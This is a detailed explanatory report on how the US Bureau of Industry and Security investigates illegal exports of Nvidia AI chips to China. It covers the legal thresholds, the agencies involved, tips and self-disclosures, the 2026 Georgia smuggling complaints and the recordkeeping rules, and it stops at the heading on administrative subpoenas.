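# How the US Bureau of Industry and Security investigates AI chip exports: tips, records requests and search warrants for email

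## Who investigates illegal chip exports and what they must prove

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, licenses exports of sensitive goods and investigates illegal exports. Since October 2022 those goods have included the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence, most of them graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by Nvidia. Data centres use thousands of these chips to train and run AI models. Sending them to China requires a licence, and for most of the time since 2022 BIS has presumed that it would refuse applications.

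Smugglers have tried to meet the demand. David Peters, the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that "there is chip smuggling, it is going on", according to the news report *US warns of AI chip smuggling fueling China’s military push*. In December 2025, the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, a case against a network it accuses of exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of AI chips to mainland China and Hong Kong. Whether a shipment is illegal depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer and the date, so investigators have to start with the export rules.

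### The chip controls

BIS writes the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). The regulations specify which goods need a licence, and for which destinations, users and uses. Each sensitive item has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), which exporters use with the destination and customer to work out whether they need a licence.

The AI chip controls began on 7 October 2022 with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). This rule created ECCN 3A090 for advanced chips and 4A090 for computers and circuit boards that contain them. A chip fell under 3A090 if it had high processing performance and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The licence requirement applied only to China, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Nvidia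 then developed GPUs for the Chinese market that fell outside the definition.

A year later BIS closed that gap with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), in force from 17 November 2023. BIS dropped the data-transfer test and relied on two measures:

- **Total processing performance** multiplies the operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 4,800.
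- **Performance density** divides that score by the area of the chip in square millimetres.

The top tier, 3A090.a, covers any chip that scores 4,800 or more, and any chip that scores 1,600 or more with a density of at least 5.92. A chip that scores exactly 1,600 reaches that density if its area is about 270 square millimetres or less. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023) explains that the density test was added because buyers could otherwise have combined many small chips to match the power of a restricted one. A lower tier, 3A090.b, covers chips that score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density between 1.6 and 5.92, and chips that score 1,600 or more with a density between 3.2 and 5.92, as Export Compliance Daily reported.

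In practice, agents seldom have to do this arithmetic because the products are well known. In *Criminal Complaint* (2025), a sworn statement in a Texas smuggling case, BIS special agent Tyler Fox classified Nvidia's H100 and H200 GPUs under 4A090.a and an 80-gigabyte A100 under 3A090.a. He classified Supermicro servers fitted with A100 boards under 5A002.z. ECCN 5A002 covers encryption equipment, and the "z" marks items that also fall under the AI chip controls. All of these products needed a licence for export to China, including Hong Kong.

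The 2023 rule extended the licence requirement from China to some forty countries, including Russia, Iran, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The list did not include Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Taiwan, so an exporter could send a rack of H100 servers to a Malaysian company without asking BIS. But the EAR still apply to American goods after they leave the United States. Sending the same rack on from Malaysia to China is a "reexport" and needs the same licence as a direct shipment to China. The original shipment to Malaysia is also illegal if the exporter knows the servers will go on to China without a licence, because ECRA forbids anyone to sell, transport, finance or forward goods knowing that a violation is intended. From November 2023, a licence was also required for shipments anywhere in the world if the customer or its ultimate parent company had its headquarters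 in China or another country under a US arms embargo. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm, for example, could not lawfully receive the servers without one.

These rules have changed several times since. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme, but in May BIS said it would not enforce it. In January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial for China with case-by-case review for a narrow range of earlier-generation chips, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. The conditions include independent testing in the United States. President Trump added a 25 percent tariff on the same chips the next day. Since 19 November 2026 most shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil have also needed a licence, under a rule described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues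 Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The chip prosecutions of 2025 and early 2026 concern earlier shipments, so the older rules on destinations still apply to them.

### The agencies

BIS's own investigators are the special agents of its Office of Export Enforcement (OEE). They are armed federal officers who can make arrests, and some come from other police work. Fox, for example, spent four years on drug cases at the Drug Enforcement Administration before joining BIS in July 2024. BIS analysts support the agents by searching export filings, licence applications and intelligence reports for suspicious trades. The bureau also posts export control officers to embassies and consulates abroad to visit foreign buyers. These officers carried out about 88 percent of BIS's end-use checks in fiscal year 2025, according to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals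 Major Increase In Export Enforcement*.

BIS works alongside larger agencies. Homeland Security Investigations (HSI), the investigative arm of the Department of Homeland Security, investigates all kinds of smuggling, and ECRA expressly preserves the department's powers. The FBI contributes counterintelligence work and has far more agents than BIS. Customs and Border Protection runs the Automated Export System, the database that receives export declarations, and has officers at the ports where goods leave. ECRA requires the enforcement agencies to share relevant information with one another, as far as protecting sources allows. BIS, HSI and the FBI worked on the Texas case together.

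Only Justice Department prosecutors, not these agencies, can bring criminal charges. The US attorney for the district handles the case, often with the department's National Security Division in Washington. An agent can swear to a criminal complaint, as Fox did before a magistrate judge in Houston on 28 November 2025, but a prosecutor has to take the case forward, and a felony trial normally requires a grand jury indictment. BIS can bring administrative cases itself, using its own lawyers.

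### Administrative cases

The acts that ECRA makes unlawful (50 U.S.C. 4819) include exporting without a required licence, making a false statement to the Commerce Department, directly or through another person, and failing to keep the records that the EAR require. Attempting, causing or conspiring in a violation is also unlawful, so an offence can occur even if the chips never reach China.

To impose a civil penalty, BIS must show that a violation took place, but it usually does not have to show what the company knew or intended. A firm that misreads the ECCN table and ships a controlled server to Shenzhen in good faith, without the required license, has still violated the EAR. Some charges do require proof of the company's state of mind even in a civil case, such as forwarding goods "with knowledge" of a violation or acting with intent to evade the rules. BIS opens the proceeding with a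 charging letter, and the company has a right to a hearing before an administrative law judge. Most large cases settle before the hearing.

BIS can fine a violator, revoke its licences and ban it from exporting controlled items. ECRA set the maximum fine for each violation at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Inflation adjustments had raised the fixed figure to about $374,000 by February 2026, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. Twice the value is therefore the maximum for any transaction above about $187,000, which would include any large server order. Peters told Congress that these sums do not deter companies, and suggested that penalties might start at four times the value of the transaction. BIS usually counts a good compliance programme in a company's favour when it sets the fine, and may also give credit for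 disclosing the violation.

Two corporate settlements show the range of penalties, though neither concerned AI chips. In February 2026 Applied Materials, which makes the machines that chip factories use, agreed to pay $252 million over shipments of equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. The recipient was on the Entity List, the public list of foreign parties to whom exports of specified goods require a licence. Gerut (2026) reported in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the equipment was worth $126 million. The settlement was twice that amount, which is the statutory maximum.

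Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, faced both kinds of case at once. In July 2025 it settled with BIS for $95 million and with the Justice Department for further sums, including $45 million in forfeitures. In its plea agreement, the company admitted that employees had transferred design technology to a Chinese university that the US government believes uses American technology to build supercomputers for nuclear and military simulation. Such parallel proceedings are common, with BIS pursuing the violation and prosecutors pursuing the people or companies that acted knowingly.

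### Criminal cases

To convict someone of a crime under ECRA, prosecutors must also prove that the defendant acted "willfully". Courts generally take this to mean that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, but prosecutors don't have to prove that the defendant knew which regulation it violated. An individual faces up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. A convicted person also forfeits the goods, the proceeds and any property used in the crime, and BIS may bar that person from exporting for up to ten years. BIS can extend the ban to related companies, which makes it harder for the person to keep exporting under a new name.

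Wilfulness is usually the hardest thing to prove. Shipping records can show that a server went to Hong Kong, but they rarely show what the seller believed, so investigators look for private messages and for attempts at concealment, which an innocent exporter would have little reason to make. Gerut reported that in a case that became public in March 2026, one man allegedly told his business partner over WeChat to delete every mention of China from a sales pitch because it would draw the government's attention. In the Texas case, Fox alleged that workers in US warehouses had replaced Nvidia's labels on GPUs with those of a company believed to be fake.

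Concealment can also be a crime in its own right, and prosecutors often charge two other offences beside ECRA:

- **Smuggling** (18 U.S.C. 554) covers anyone who knowingly sends goods out of the country contrary to any US law or regulation. It extends to people who buy, hide or move the goods beforehand, knowing that someone intends to export them illegally. The maximum sentence is ten years.
- **False filing** (13 U.S.C. 305) concerns the Electronic Export Information, the declaration of contents, value, parties and destination that an exporter or its agent must file for goods worth $2,500 or more, and for any goods that need a licence. Knowingly filing false information, or knowingly failing to file, carries up to five years.

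The false filing is often the easiest of these for prosecutors to prove, because they can compare the document with the goods. The Texas network allegedly declared its GPUs as "adapters", "adapter modules" or "contactor controllers".

ECRA sets no limitation period, so the general federal limit of five years applies to both civil penalties and criminal charges. The first chip controls took effect in October 2022, so the time limit on the earliest violations will begin to run out in October 2027. This constrains investigators because most export investigations take years, as a defence lawyer told Gerut.

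In February 2026, Peters asked Congress for a ten-year statute of limitations on export control violations. A House bill that followed in April would provide it, according to the Office of Congressman Ryan Mackenzie's *Mackenzie, Castro Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Strengthen Export Control Enforcement* (2026). So would the bill Senators Husted and Warner introduced in August, the U.S. Senate's *To provide for a ten-year statute of limitations for export control violations* (2026). Congress had already made the same change for sanctions violations in April 2024, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Doubles Statute of Limitations for Many Sanctions Violations* (2024). Until it does so for ECRA, investigators may have only five years to pursue a case over a smuggled GPU.

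### What BIS may do, and when it needs a judge

The bureau's investigative powers are in the U.S. Code's *Enforcement* section (50 U.S.C. 4820). Much of what they permit requires no court at all.

| Power in the statute | Role of a judge |
|---|---|
| Issue orders and guidelines | None |
| Require, inspect and obtain books, records and other information from anyone subject to ECRA | None |
| Take sworn testimony and issue subpoenas for witnesses or documents | None at the start. If the recipient refuses, a federal district court can order compliance and punish further refusal as contempt |
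| Conduct investigations inside and outside the United States, including undercover | None in general, though particular steps may need a warrant |
| Inspect, search and detain goods, and the vehicles, ships or aircraft believed to carry them | None at the border or with consent. Elsewhere a search may need a warrant |
| Seize goods | Agents need probable cause and usually a warrant, with exceptions |
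| Issue temporary denial orders, which stop a party from exporting before a case is decided | None |
| Carry firearms | None |
| Inspect foreign buyers before a licence and verify goods after shipment | None |
| Execute warrants and make arrests | A judge issues the warrants. The Constitution permits some arrests without one |

The Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches, limits what OEE agents may do. In its regulation on their authority (15 CFR 758.7), the Bureau of Industry and Security accepts that limit and lists the recognised exceptions to the need for a warrant: consent, emergencies, searches that accompany a lawful arrest, and border searches. Within that limit, agents may inspect and hold goods at ports, in factories and on the premises of freight forwarders, the companies that arrange transport and often file the export papers. They may also stop the loading of a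 ship or aircraft.

An agent who wants the contents of an email account needs a warrant from a judge, based on probable cause, meaning facts that give a fair probability that the account contains evidence of a crime. The federal wiretap statute, which ECRA amended, covers live interception and requires a judge to approve each order.

Under ECRA, a person cannot refuse a BIS demand by invoking the right against self-incrimination, but an individual who claims the privilege receives immunity, so prosecutors cannot use the compelled testimony against that individual. Forcing an answer may therefore help an administrative case but damage a criminal one. The law also keeps evidence from BIS investigations confidential unless the Secretary of Commerce finds that releasing it is in the national interest, so outsiders learn most about the bureau's methods from prosecutors' court filings. The chair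 or senior minority member of a congressional committee with jurisdiction can request the information.

### The order of an investigation

A typical case starts with a lead, such as a whistleblower's report, a suspicious export filing or a failed visit to a foreign buyer. Analysts and agents compare the lead with records the government already holds, especially past filings and licence applications. They then request or subpoena records from suppliers, freight forwarders and banks, and interview employees. If the goods are still in the country, agents can inspect and detain them. If the goods have left, an export control officer can look for them at the declared address.

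If investigators find signs of deliberate evasion, they bring in a prosecutor, who can use grand jury subpoenas and seek warrants to search email accounts, homes or offices. The Justice Department may then bring charges, BIS may issue a charging letter, or both. Many cases end with a lesser action, such as a warning letter, of which BIS sent 455 in fiscal year 2025.

Real investigations skip steps and return to earlier ones. In the Texas case, according to Fox, agents learned on 10 May 2025 of pallets of Nvidia GPUs in a New Jersey warehouse, allegedly bound for China. Two days later, agents, one of them undercover, went inside and watched people change the labels. BIS detained the goods, and agents interviewed a representative of the logistics company that same month. The people trying to recover the GPUs then allegedly offered $1 million for their release and worked out a false story to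 tell BIS. This gave investigators evidence of intent that shipping records could not have supplied. Fox signed the complaint six months later.

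## How a case opens: tips, company reports and the bureau's own monitoring

The lead in the Texas case took agents to a warehouse, where they could inspect the goods. Other leads provide less evidence, such as an email from a stranger or a supplier's doubts about an order it has not yet shipped. Companies also report their own violations, other agencies pass on information, and BIS analysts search trade records. Most people who send BIS a lead have their own reasons for doing so, and agents have to consider those reasons when deciding how much to believe.

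### Reporting a violation to BIS

Anyone can report a suspected violation by calling a hotline or filling in an online form. BIS's *Confidential Enforcement Lead/Tip Form* asks who was involved and whether the sender has reported the matter before or told any other agency. Senders can attach up to 100 megabytes of documents and images.

People can submit tips anonymously, but BIS warns that it may not be able to investigate an anonymous tip properly without enough detail, since agents may be unable to ask follow-up questions. BIS now says only that an OEE special agent may contact people who leave their names. On an older form, *Reporting Possible Violations*, the bureau told senders that an agent would telephone them in most cases.

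ECRA's confidentiality rule covers the identity of people who send tips, and BIS can generally withhold their names when it answers freedom of information requests. Senders can also ask BIS to limit how widely it shares their names internally. An employee who sends a tip still risks being identified. If only four people received an email, the employer may work out who leaked it as soon as agents ask about it.

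BIS's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), a notice about the paperwork involved in reporting, describes what can happen next. The bureau can close the matter, send a warning letter, refer the matter to prosecutors, or propose charges and try to settle before it issues a formal charging letter.

In a February notice, BIS estimated that 660 respondents would send it tips or self-disclosures and that each would spend almost three hours on the task. This is a paperwork estimate, not a count of tips received. BIS also proposed extra questions on the online form to help it sort tips, and in May it said it would add them. It did not explain in either notice how it ranks tips.

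### Employees, business partners and competitors

Employee tips are "a surprisingly common source of leads", according to *How Does the Government Learn About Export Violations*, a guide from the export control office at Berkeley Lab, a US national laboratory. An employee may have internal emails, know the real customer's name, or remember what the sales manager said when someone raised China. Some employees report out of conscience, and others after losing their jobs or because they fear being blamed.

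An employee with a grudge may send genuine documents but leave out those that help the company. For example, three emails may seem damaging until agents read a fourth in which a lawyer approved the sale. Agents therefore need the whole thread from the company or the email provider, and they can check its dates and quantities against the export filings.

Customers and sales representatives sometimes call the hotline during a commercial dispute. Berkeley Lab describes a party that knows of a violation in the deal and reports it to gain leverage. The caller often has the contract, the invoices and the delivery address, so the tip may be very specific. The caller may also have taken part in the violation and want to shift the blame. Bank and freight records are a good way to check the caller's account because they show who paid, who collected the goods and when the parties fell out.

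A competitor usually knows more about the market than about a particular sale. It may notice that a distributor with no known customers has bought hundreds of scarce servers, or that someone in Shenzhen is offering H100s at a price that makes sense only if they were smuggled. Because a competitor seldom has documents and benefits if BIS investigates its rival, an agent would want an independent sign of a violation, such as an export filing that does not fit the distributor's business, before spending much time on the tip.

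### What sellers notice

Sellers see an order before the goods leave, which makes them potentially the most useful source. In *Things to Look for in Export Transactions*, BIS lists warning signs and asks sellers to report suspected violations. A buyer may decline routine installation, training or maintenance, or become evasive when asked whether the product will stay in the country. Other signs include vague delivery dates, an odd shipping route, and a freight forwarder named as the final destination. In May 2025 BIS added signs specific to AI chips, including a data centre that cannot confirm it has the power and cooling to run them.

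A seller cannot ignore such signs and claim ignorance later, because "knowledge" under the EAR includes deliberately avoiding the facts. The seller has to resolve the doubt or refuse the sale. But in 2023 and 2024, when the orders in the Georgia case were placed, the rules did not generally require sellers to tell BIS about orders they refused. A smuggler rejected by one supplier could try another, and BIS might not hear about either attempt.

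When a seller reports an order, it can hand over the order itself, the buyer's certifications, the correspondence and the payment details. It also has an interest in showing that it acted promptly. An agent can check whether it did by comparing when the sales staff first saw a problem with when the company stopped the order.

Sellers' checks can also fail. Alan Hsu, a Texas businessman who pleaded guilty in October 2025 in Operation Gatekeeper, ordered 300 Nvidia baseboards from Lenovo for $55.6 million, as The Wire China reported from court documents. The boards carried 800 H100 and 1,600 H200 GPUs. Hsu falsely told Lenovo that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. Lenovo agreed to split the order into three transactions and arranged to release the first 32 boards from its distribution centre, but BIS agents stopped them in Atlanta in February 2025.

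### Voluntary self-disclosures

A company that discovers its own violation can report it to OEE in a voluntary self-disclosure. The disclosure normally explains what the company shipped, to whom and why, and includes supporting records. This is often the most complete kind of lead, because the company has already done much of the investigating. But its lawyers will usually want the violation to look like a mistake. Agents have to check whether internal emails support that explanation, whether the company searched far enough back, and whether it has identified the people who made the decisions.

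BIS lets companies report minor or technical violations through a fast track that requires a shorter written account. An unlicensed shipment of H100 servers to China probably would not qualify.

The main incentive for a company to disclose its own violation is a lower fine. Even in an egregious case, disclosure limits the base penalty to half the statutory maximum, according to Compliance Chief 360's *Memo Highlights Incentives for Self-Disclosing U.S. Export Control Violations*. If a company illegally exported $10 million worth of servers in one transaction, the maximum fine would be $20 million, so BIS would set a base penalty of no more than $10 million and then adjust it for other factors.

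In April 2023 Matthew Axelrod, then the Assistant Secretary for Export Enforcement, announced that BIS would treat a company's deliberate decision not to disclose a significant possible violation as an aggravating factor. Companies that make that choice "risk incurring concrete costs", according to the memo quoted in WTTL's *Axelrod Clarifies Self Disclosure Policy*. BIS listed the memo with two others, from 2022 and 2024, when it revised its disclosure rules in the Federal Register (2024). The policy applies to violations that a company's compliance programme has uncovered, so it puts no direct pressure on a company that never looks for them, although a weak compliance programme may count against that company in other ways.

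Under the regulation on self-disclosure (15 CFR 764.5), BIS gives credit only if the information reaches OEE before the government has learned the same thing elsewhere and opened an inquiry. A company could therefore lose credit for a Friday disclosure if an employee sent in a tip on Monday. A company that suspects an insider has noticed the problem has good reason to disclose quickly.

The regulation covers only BIS's administrative penalties, so a company that wants leniency from prosecutors must also approach the Justice Department's National Security Division.

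### Other agencies and BIS's own monitoring

Customs officers may find a shipment whose weight or value does not fit its description. HSI or the FBI may come across a chip deal while investigating something else. Banks report suspicious payments to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). Since 2022, FinCEN has asked them to mark reports of suspected evasion of export controls with a special code so that investigators can find them.

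Referrals of this kind tend to be reliable but narrow. A bank can see that a small trading company in Hong Kong sent $5 million to a distributor in Texas, but it may not know what the company bought. The referring agency has no commercial interest in the outcome, though it may be handing over a case it does not want to pursue itself. If the information comes from intelligence work, the agency may not allow prosecutors to use it in court. Agents then have to prove the same facts with invoices, shipping papers and witnesses.

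BIS can also find leads in the government's own trade records. Analysts can search export filings for new companies that receive very expensive equipment, or for several buyers at one address. BIS's monitoring flagged Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Many honest start-ups also look odd in such data, so an unusual pattern justifies little more than further checks. Analysts can then examine company registers and the buyer's premises, or ask an export control officer to visit.

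Screening export filings has two weaknesses in chip cases. An analyst searching for GPUs may miss servers that a smuggler has declared as "adapters". The filings also cover only exports from the United States, while diversion often happens later, in other countries.

An indictment from March 2026 illustrates the second problem. Prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and a colleague named Chang of conspiring to supply Chinese buyers. According to Fortune (2026), the two allegedly had executives at a Southeast Asian company order servers as if for its own use. Supermicro assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and then delivered them to the Southeast Asian company, which allegedly passed them to a logistics firm. US filings would have shown an American manufacturer shipping its products to its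 own site in Taiwan.

### The Georgia case

A second case from March 2026 began with an anonymous email. On 20 March, the federal court in the Northern District of Georgia issued criminal complaints accusing three men of conspiring to smuggle and to violate export controls. Tommy Shad English ran a Georgia company that distributed IT equipment, Matthew Kelly ran a systems integration business in New York, and Stanley Yi Zheng ran a Hong Kong company that supposedly sold fitness electronics. The complaints are allegations, and all three men are presumed innocent.

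According to the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle*, the three defendants began planning in about May 2023 to buy servers in the name of Thai companies and divert them to China. A genuine Thai buyer could have received the servers without a licence at the time, so the case depends on where the defendants intended the servers to go.

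In October 2023, English ordered 750 servers from a California company for about $170 million. Of the servers, 600 contained chips that needed a licence for export to China. He signed a certification that the servers were not going there, and in January 2024 he paid more than $20 million towards the order.

The server maker then began preparing a compliance review. English asked it to add Zheng and Kelly to the email thread. The company replied that Zheng's firm was based in China and called it "odd" that nobody from the Thai buyer was copied in. In early February, the chip maker tried and failed to verify the end user in Thailand. The server maker put the order on hold and refunded the money, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*.

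English tried again in April, allegedly for a second Thai company. The Department of Justice says this order was for 500 servers, while CRN says it was for 500 H100 GPUs. The order also failed, and none of the men is accused of getting any chips to China.

Prosecutors named neither company. CRN concluded that the server maker was probably Supermicro, based on a model number the government had left visible on a purchase order, and that the chip maker was probably Nvidia. Nvidia told CRN that the would-be smugglers "did not receive GPUs from us". Prosecutors did not charge Supermicro.

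#### Who sent the tip

Press accounts disagree about how BIS found out. CRN, which obtained the charging document, reported that BIS received an anonymous email in early 2024. The email said that English's company was taking part in transshipping controlled computer parts to China, or trying to. The sender attached screenshots of emails between English, Zheng and others about the server deal.

Lucas (2026), in *‘Do Not Mention China’*, wrote instead that, according to the complaint, Nvidia and Supermicro had tipped off law enforcement. CRN's version is stronger because it quotes the tip, whereas court clerks in Georgia and New Jersey had told Lucas's outlet that the filings were not yet available. The Department of Justice also describes the companies' doubts about the order but does not say that either company made a report to the government.

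Both versions could be partly true if an employee of one of the companies sent the email privately. Whoever took the screenshots had access to the correspondence. The server maker's staff and the defendants were on at least some of it, and any of the defendants could have shown it to someone else. The sender's identity is not public.

#### How large the order was

Sources also differ on the size of the first order. The Department of Justice refers to 750 servers for about $170 million. CRN found a purchase order dated 29 December 2023 in the charging document, for 232 servers at a total of $61,788,560.

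The December purchase order was most likely a first instalment of the October order, much like the split order that Hsu placed with Lenovo, although neither account confirms this. The purchase order works out at exactly $266,330 per server. At that price, the 600 restricted servers in the October order would have cost about $160 million, leaving roughly $10 million for the other 150. That is about $68,000 each, which is plausible for servers without the restricted chips. English's payment of just over $20 million would also be about a third of the purchase order, a more usual deposit than 12 percent of the whole October order.

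#### What the tip left to prove

The email gave BIS a company to investigate, a second name and a suspected route. It arrived at about the time the sale was failing, so investigators could look into an ongoing transaction.

Screenshots are easy to fake, so agents needed the original emails. They also had to confirm that the servers contained restricted chips and show that the Thai buyer was a front, since plenty of genuine deals involve a middleman in Hong Kong. Above all, they needed evidence that the three men had agreed to break the law, to prove a conspiracy. The server maker's records could supply the order, the certifications and the payment, but not the men's private conversations.

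That evidence came two years later. On 13 February 2026, Kelly landed at Newark airport on a flight from Rome. Customs and Homeland Security officers stopped him and detained his phone and laptop during a border search, CRN reported. Investigators found a WhatsApp group called "GPU Partnership" on the phone. The court issued the complaints five weeks after the stop.

The timing suggests that investigators waited for Kelly to travel, although the government has not said so. Border searches need no warrant, but federal appeals courts disagree about whether officers need specific suspicion before a thorough electronic search of a phone. The Eleventh Circuit, which covers Georgia, held in *United States v. Touset* (2018) that they do not. Here, the tip and the abandoned order would have given officers grounds for suspicion anyway.

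The messages go back to June 2023, when Kelly wrote that a supplier wanted more details about English's company, its customers and its revenue. "I'm not breaking my back. I fake these weeks ago", English replied, according to the Department of Justice. In July, Zheng sent the group a message about the chips' market value in China. Prosecutors argue from these messages that all three men knew where the servers were going.

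In March 2024, after the first order had failed, Kelly drafted a message to recruit new partners. He wrote that he had customers in China, "but it's a banned country for distribution". Zheng told him 28 minutes later to take out China. Kelly answered that he had already told other people much the same. Zheng allegedly replied, "We just talk about it, no one can hold it as evidence[] against us".

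This exchange is strong evidence against Kelly and Zheng, because it suggests that they knew of the ban and wanted to hide the destination. The evidence against English is more mixed. According to CRN, he wrote in the group chat that he wanted nothing illegal to go on and would want that in writing. He added that the suppliers were very strict about who got the chips and that he could not risk his partnership with them. His lawyers could argue from this that he was cautious and that the others misled him. Prosecutors could answer that he knew the rules and signed the certifications anyway.

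Zheng was arrested on 22 March 2026, and the government asked a court in California to hold him without bail. Kelly and English surrendered three days later.

### Paying for tips

The Georgia tipster had little reason to expect payment. In an April 2023 memo, BIS promised "substantial financial rewards" to people whose tips about others lead to successful enforcement, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Policy Memo to Incentivize More Disclosures of Export Violations* (2023). The money comes from a FinCEN programme for reports of sanctions violations and money laundering, which can pay 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected in a large case. An export violation counts if it is connected to such a case. A tip about Nvidia servers going to Iran might therefore qualify, because the United States has a broad sanctions programme against Iran, but a tip about the same servers going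 to an ordinary company in Shenzhen probably would not.

If a company reports someone else's violation and BIS takes action, the bureau will count that in the company's favour in any future case against it, even one about unrelated conduct, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Exporters Under Increasing Pressure to Disclose Violations*.

Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act in April 2025. The bill would create a whistleblower programme at BIS itself, pay informants 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information, and protect them from retaliation.

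The best argument for rewards is that insiders have the evidence BIS finds hardest to get. A warehouse manager in Malaysia can see where the servers go after delivery, and a sales assistant in Taiwan may know that the stated buyer has no data centre. BIS can't easily compel either of them to talk, and both could lose their jobs or worse if they did. A large reward, paid out of the fine, may persuade them. If the bill's percentages had applied to the $252 million penalty against Applied Materials, an informant could have earned between $25 million and $76 million.

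Rewards also attract weak tips. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, has paid informants on similar terms since 2011. It received about 3,000 whistleblower tips in fiscal year 2012 and about 25,000 in fiscal year 2024, when two people sent more than 14,000 of them. Even a small fraction of that volume would burden BIS, which expects a few hundred reports. Offering rewards only in cases with a minimum fine limits how many people get paid, but someone still has to read every tip. The extra questions on BIS's form would help only if the bureau has enough analysts to act on the answers.

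Tying the reward to the fine causes other problems. A smuggler's shell company may have no money left to collect, and an informant who helps stop a sale before anything ships may earn nothing. Someone who waits until the violation has grown could earn more. At trial, defence lawyers can tell the jury that the main witness stands to make millions from a conviction. Even so, chip smuggling leaves so little trace in US records that a few good insiders would probably be worth the extra work of sorting tips. BIS could reduce that work by first reviewing tips that come with documents or first-hand knowledge.

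### Whether sellers can be relied on

A seller that reports a customer gives up a sale and may draw attention to its own past shipments. In the Georgia case, the server maker and the chip maker still turned down an order worth about $170 million. The threat of a fine or an export ban gave them good reason to refuse. Nvidia told CRN that the case proves its due diligence works.

The case is good evidence that sellers will refuse a suspicious order from an outsider, but much weaker evidence that they will report one. The public accounts do not show that either company reported the order to BIS, and about two months after it collapsed, English allegedly approached the same server maker with a new Thai buyer. A prompt report might have let agents set up a controlled shipment or an undercover meeting while English still expected delivery.

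The incentives are worse when the seller's own executives are involved. If CRN identified the server maker correctly, the company that questioned English's order in January 2024 was Supermicro, where Liaw ran business development. Prosecutors accuse Liaw and two others of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers, and they date his alleged conduct to 2024 and 2025. Supermicro said the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls and included efforts to get around export control laws. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) notes that the company had pleaded guilty in 2006 over sales that reached Iran.

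A compliance department can catch an unknown buyer with a badly faked company profile, but it is much less likely to catch a senior colleague who knows what it checks and can tell the buyer how to answer. Leads on schemes involving senior staff are more likely to come from a junior employee, a warehouse worker or a customs officer than from a report by the company.

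## Requests for records from suppliers, freight forwarders and banks

A lead usually gives agents a company to look into and a suspicion about where its goods went. To test the suspicion, they need to know what the company bought, how it shipped the goods and who paid. BIS can look up export filings itself, but server makers, distributors, freight forwarders and banks hold most of the other documents. Agents can ask for these informally, demand them under the recordkeeping rules, issue a subpoena, or work with a prosecutor who issues a grand jury subpoena.

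### Voluntary requests

Any OEE agent can visit or call a company and ask for help. The company can refuse, but if it agrees, it can hand over almost anything it owns, including records it had no duty to keep. Privacy laws limit what banks and email providers may volunteer about their customers. An employee who answers an agent's questions has to tell the truth, because lying to a federal agent is a crime.

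The agent can ask the company not to tell its customer about the visit, but cannot require it to stay silent. A voluntary request therefore works best with a supplier that has no interest in protecting the buyer. Such a request is quick, and staff can explain what a part number means or why a salesperson doubted an order. Agents may want the records for a single order or, as in the Megaspeed investigation, a chip maker's sales records.

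Under *Part 762*, the recordkeeping part of the EAR, once BIS or another agency asks for a record, even informally, the holder may not destroy it without that agency's written permission. This applies even to records past the normal retention period.

### Records that companies must keep

Part 762 of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) applies to anyone under US jurisdiction who takes part in an export, and it expressly includes forwarding agents. It also applies to people abroad who have to keep records under any other part of the EAR. Everyone covered must keep contracts, correspondence, notes, financial records and export control documents for five years. The five years run from the export, from any later reexport or diversion that the holder knows about, or from the end of the transaction, whichever comes last. An exporter that learns in 2026 that its 2024 shipment to Malaysia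 went on to China in 2025 has to keep the records until 2030.

The recordkeeping rule, Part 762, has gaps that matter in chip cases. It exempts 36 kinds of document, including sales summaries and most warranty certificates, so an agent who wants the total number of H100 servers sold to Malaysia may have to add up individual orders. Exporters must record the serial numbers of certain firearms, but the rule has no similar requirement for chips. If a seller puts serial numbers on an invoice, it has to keep the invoice. A seller need not keep a mere enquiry that it turned down, unless a prudent exporter would have expected the deal to lead to a violation.

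ECRA lets BIS "require" records, but under the regulation BIS may ask companies in the United States to let it inspect and copy records free of charge, and it encourages them to cooperate voluntarily. If a company refuses, BIS can issue a subpoena. People abroad "shall produce" their records on request, although BIS has much less power to enforce this. Part 762 does not forbid a company from telling its customer about a request.

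An agent might request records because a request doesn't require a prosecutor and the company already knows it must keep the documents. A company that stores its records as digital images must also be able to find all its records of a transaction by party, country or document number.

The five-year retention period matches the current time limit for bringing a case. If Congress extends that limit to ten years, companies could still lawfully destroy their records after five unless BIS also changes Part 762. The Treasury extended its retention period for sanctions records to ten years in March 2025.

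### Administrative subpoenas

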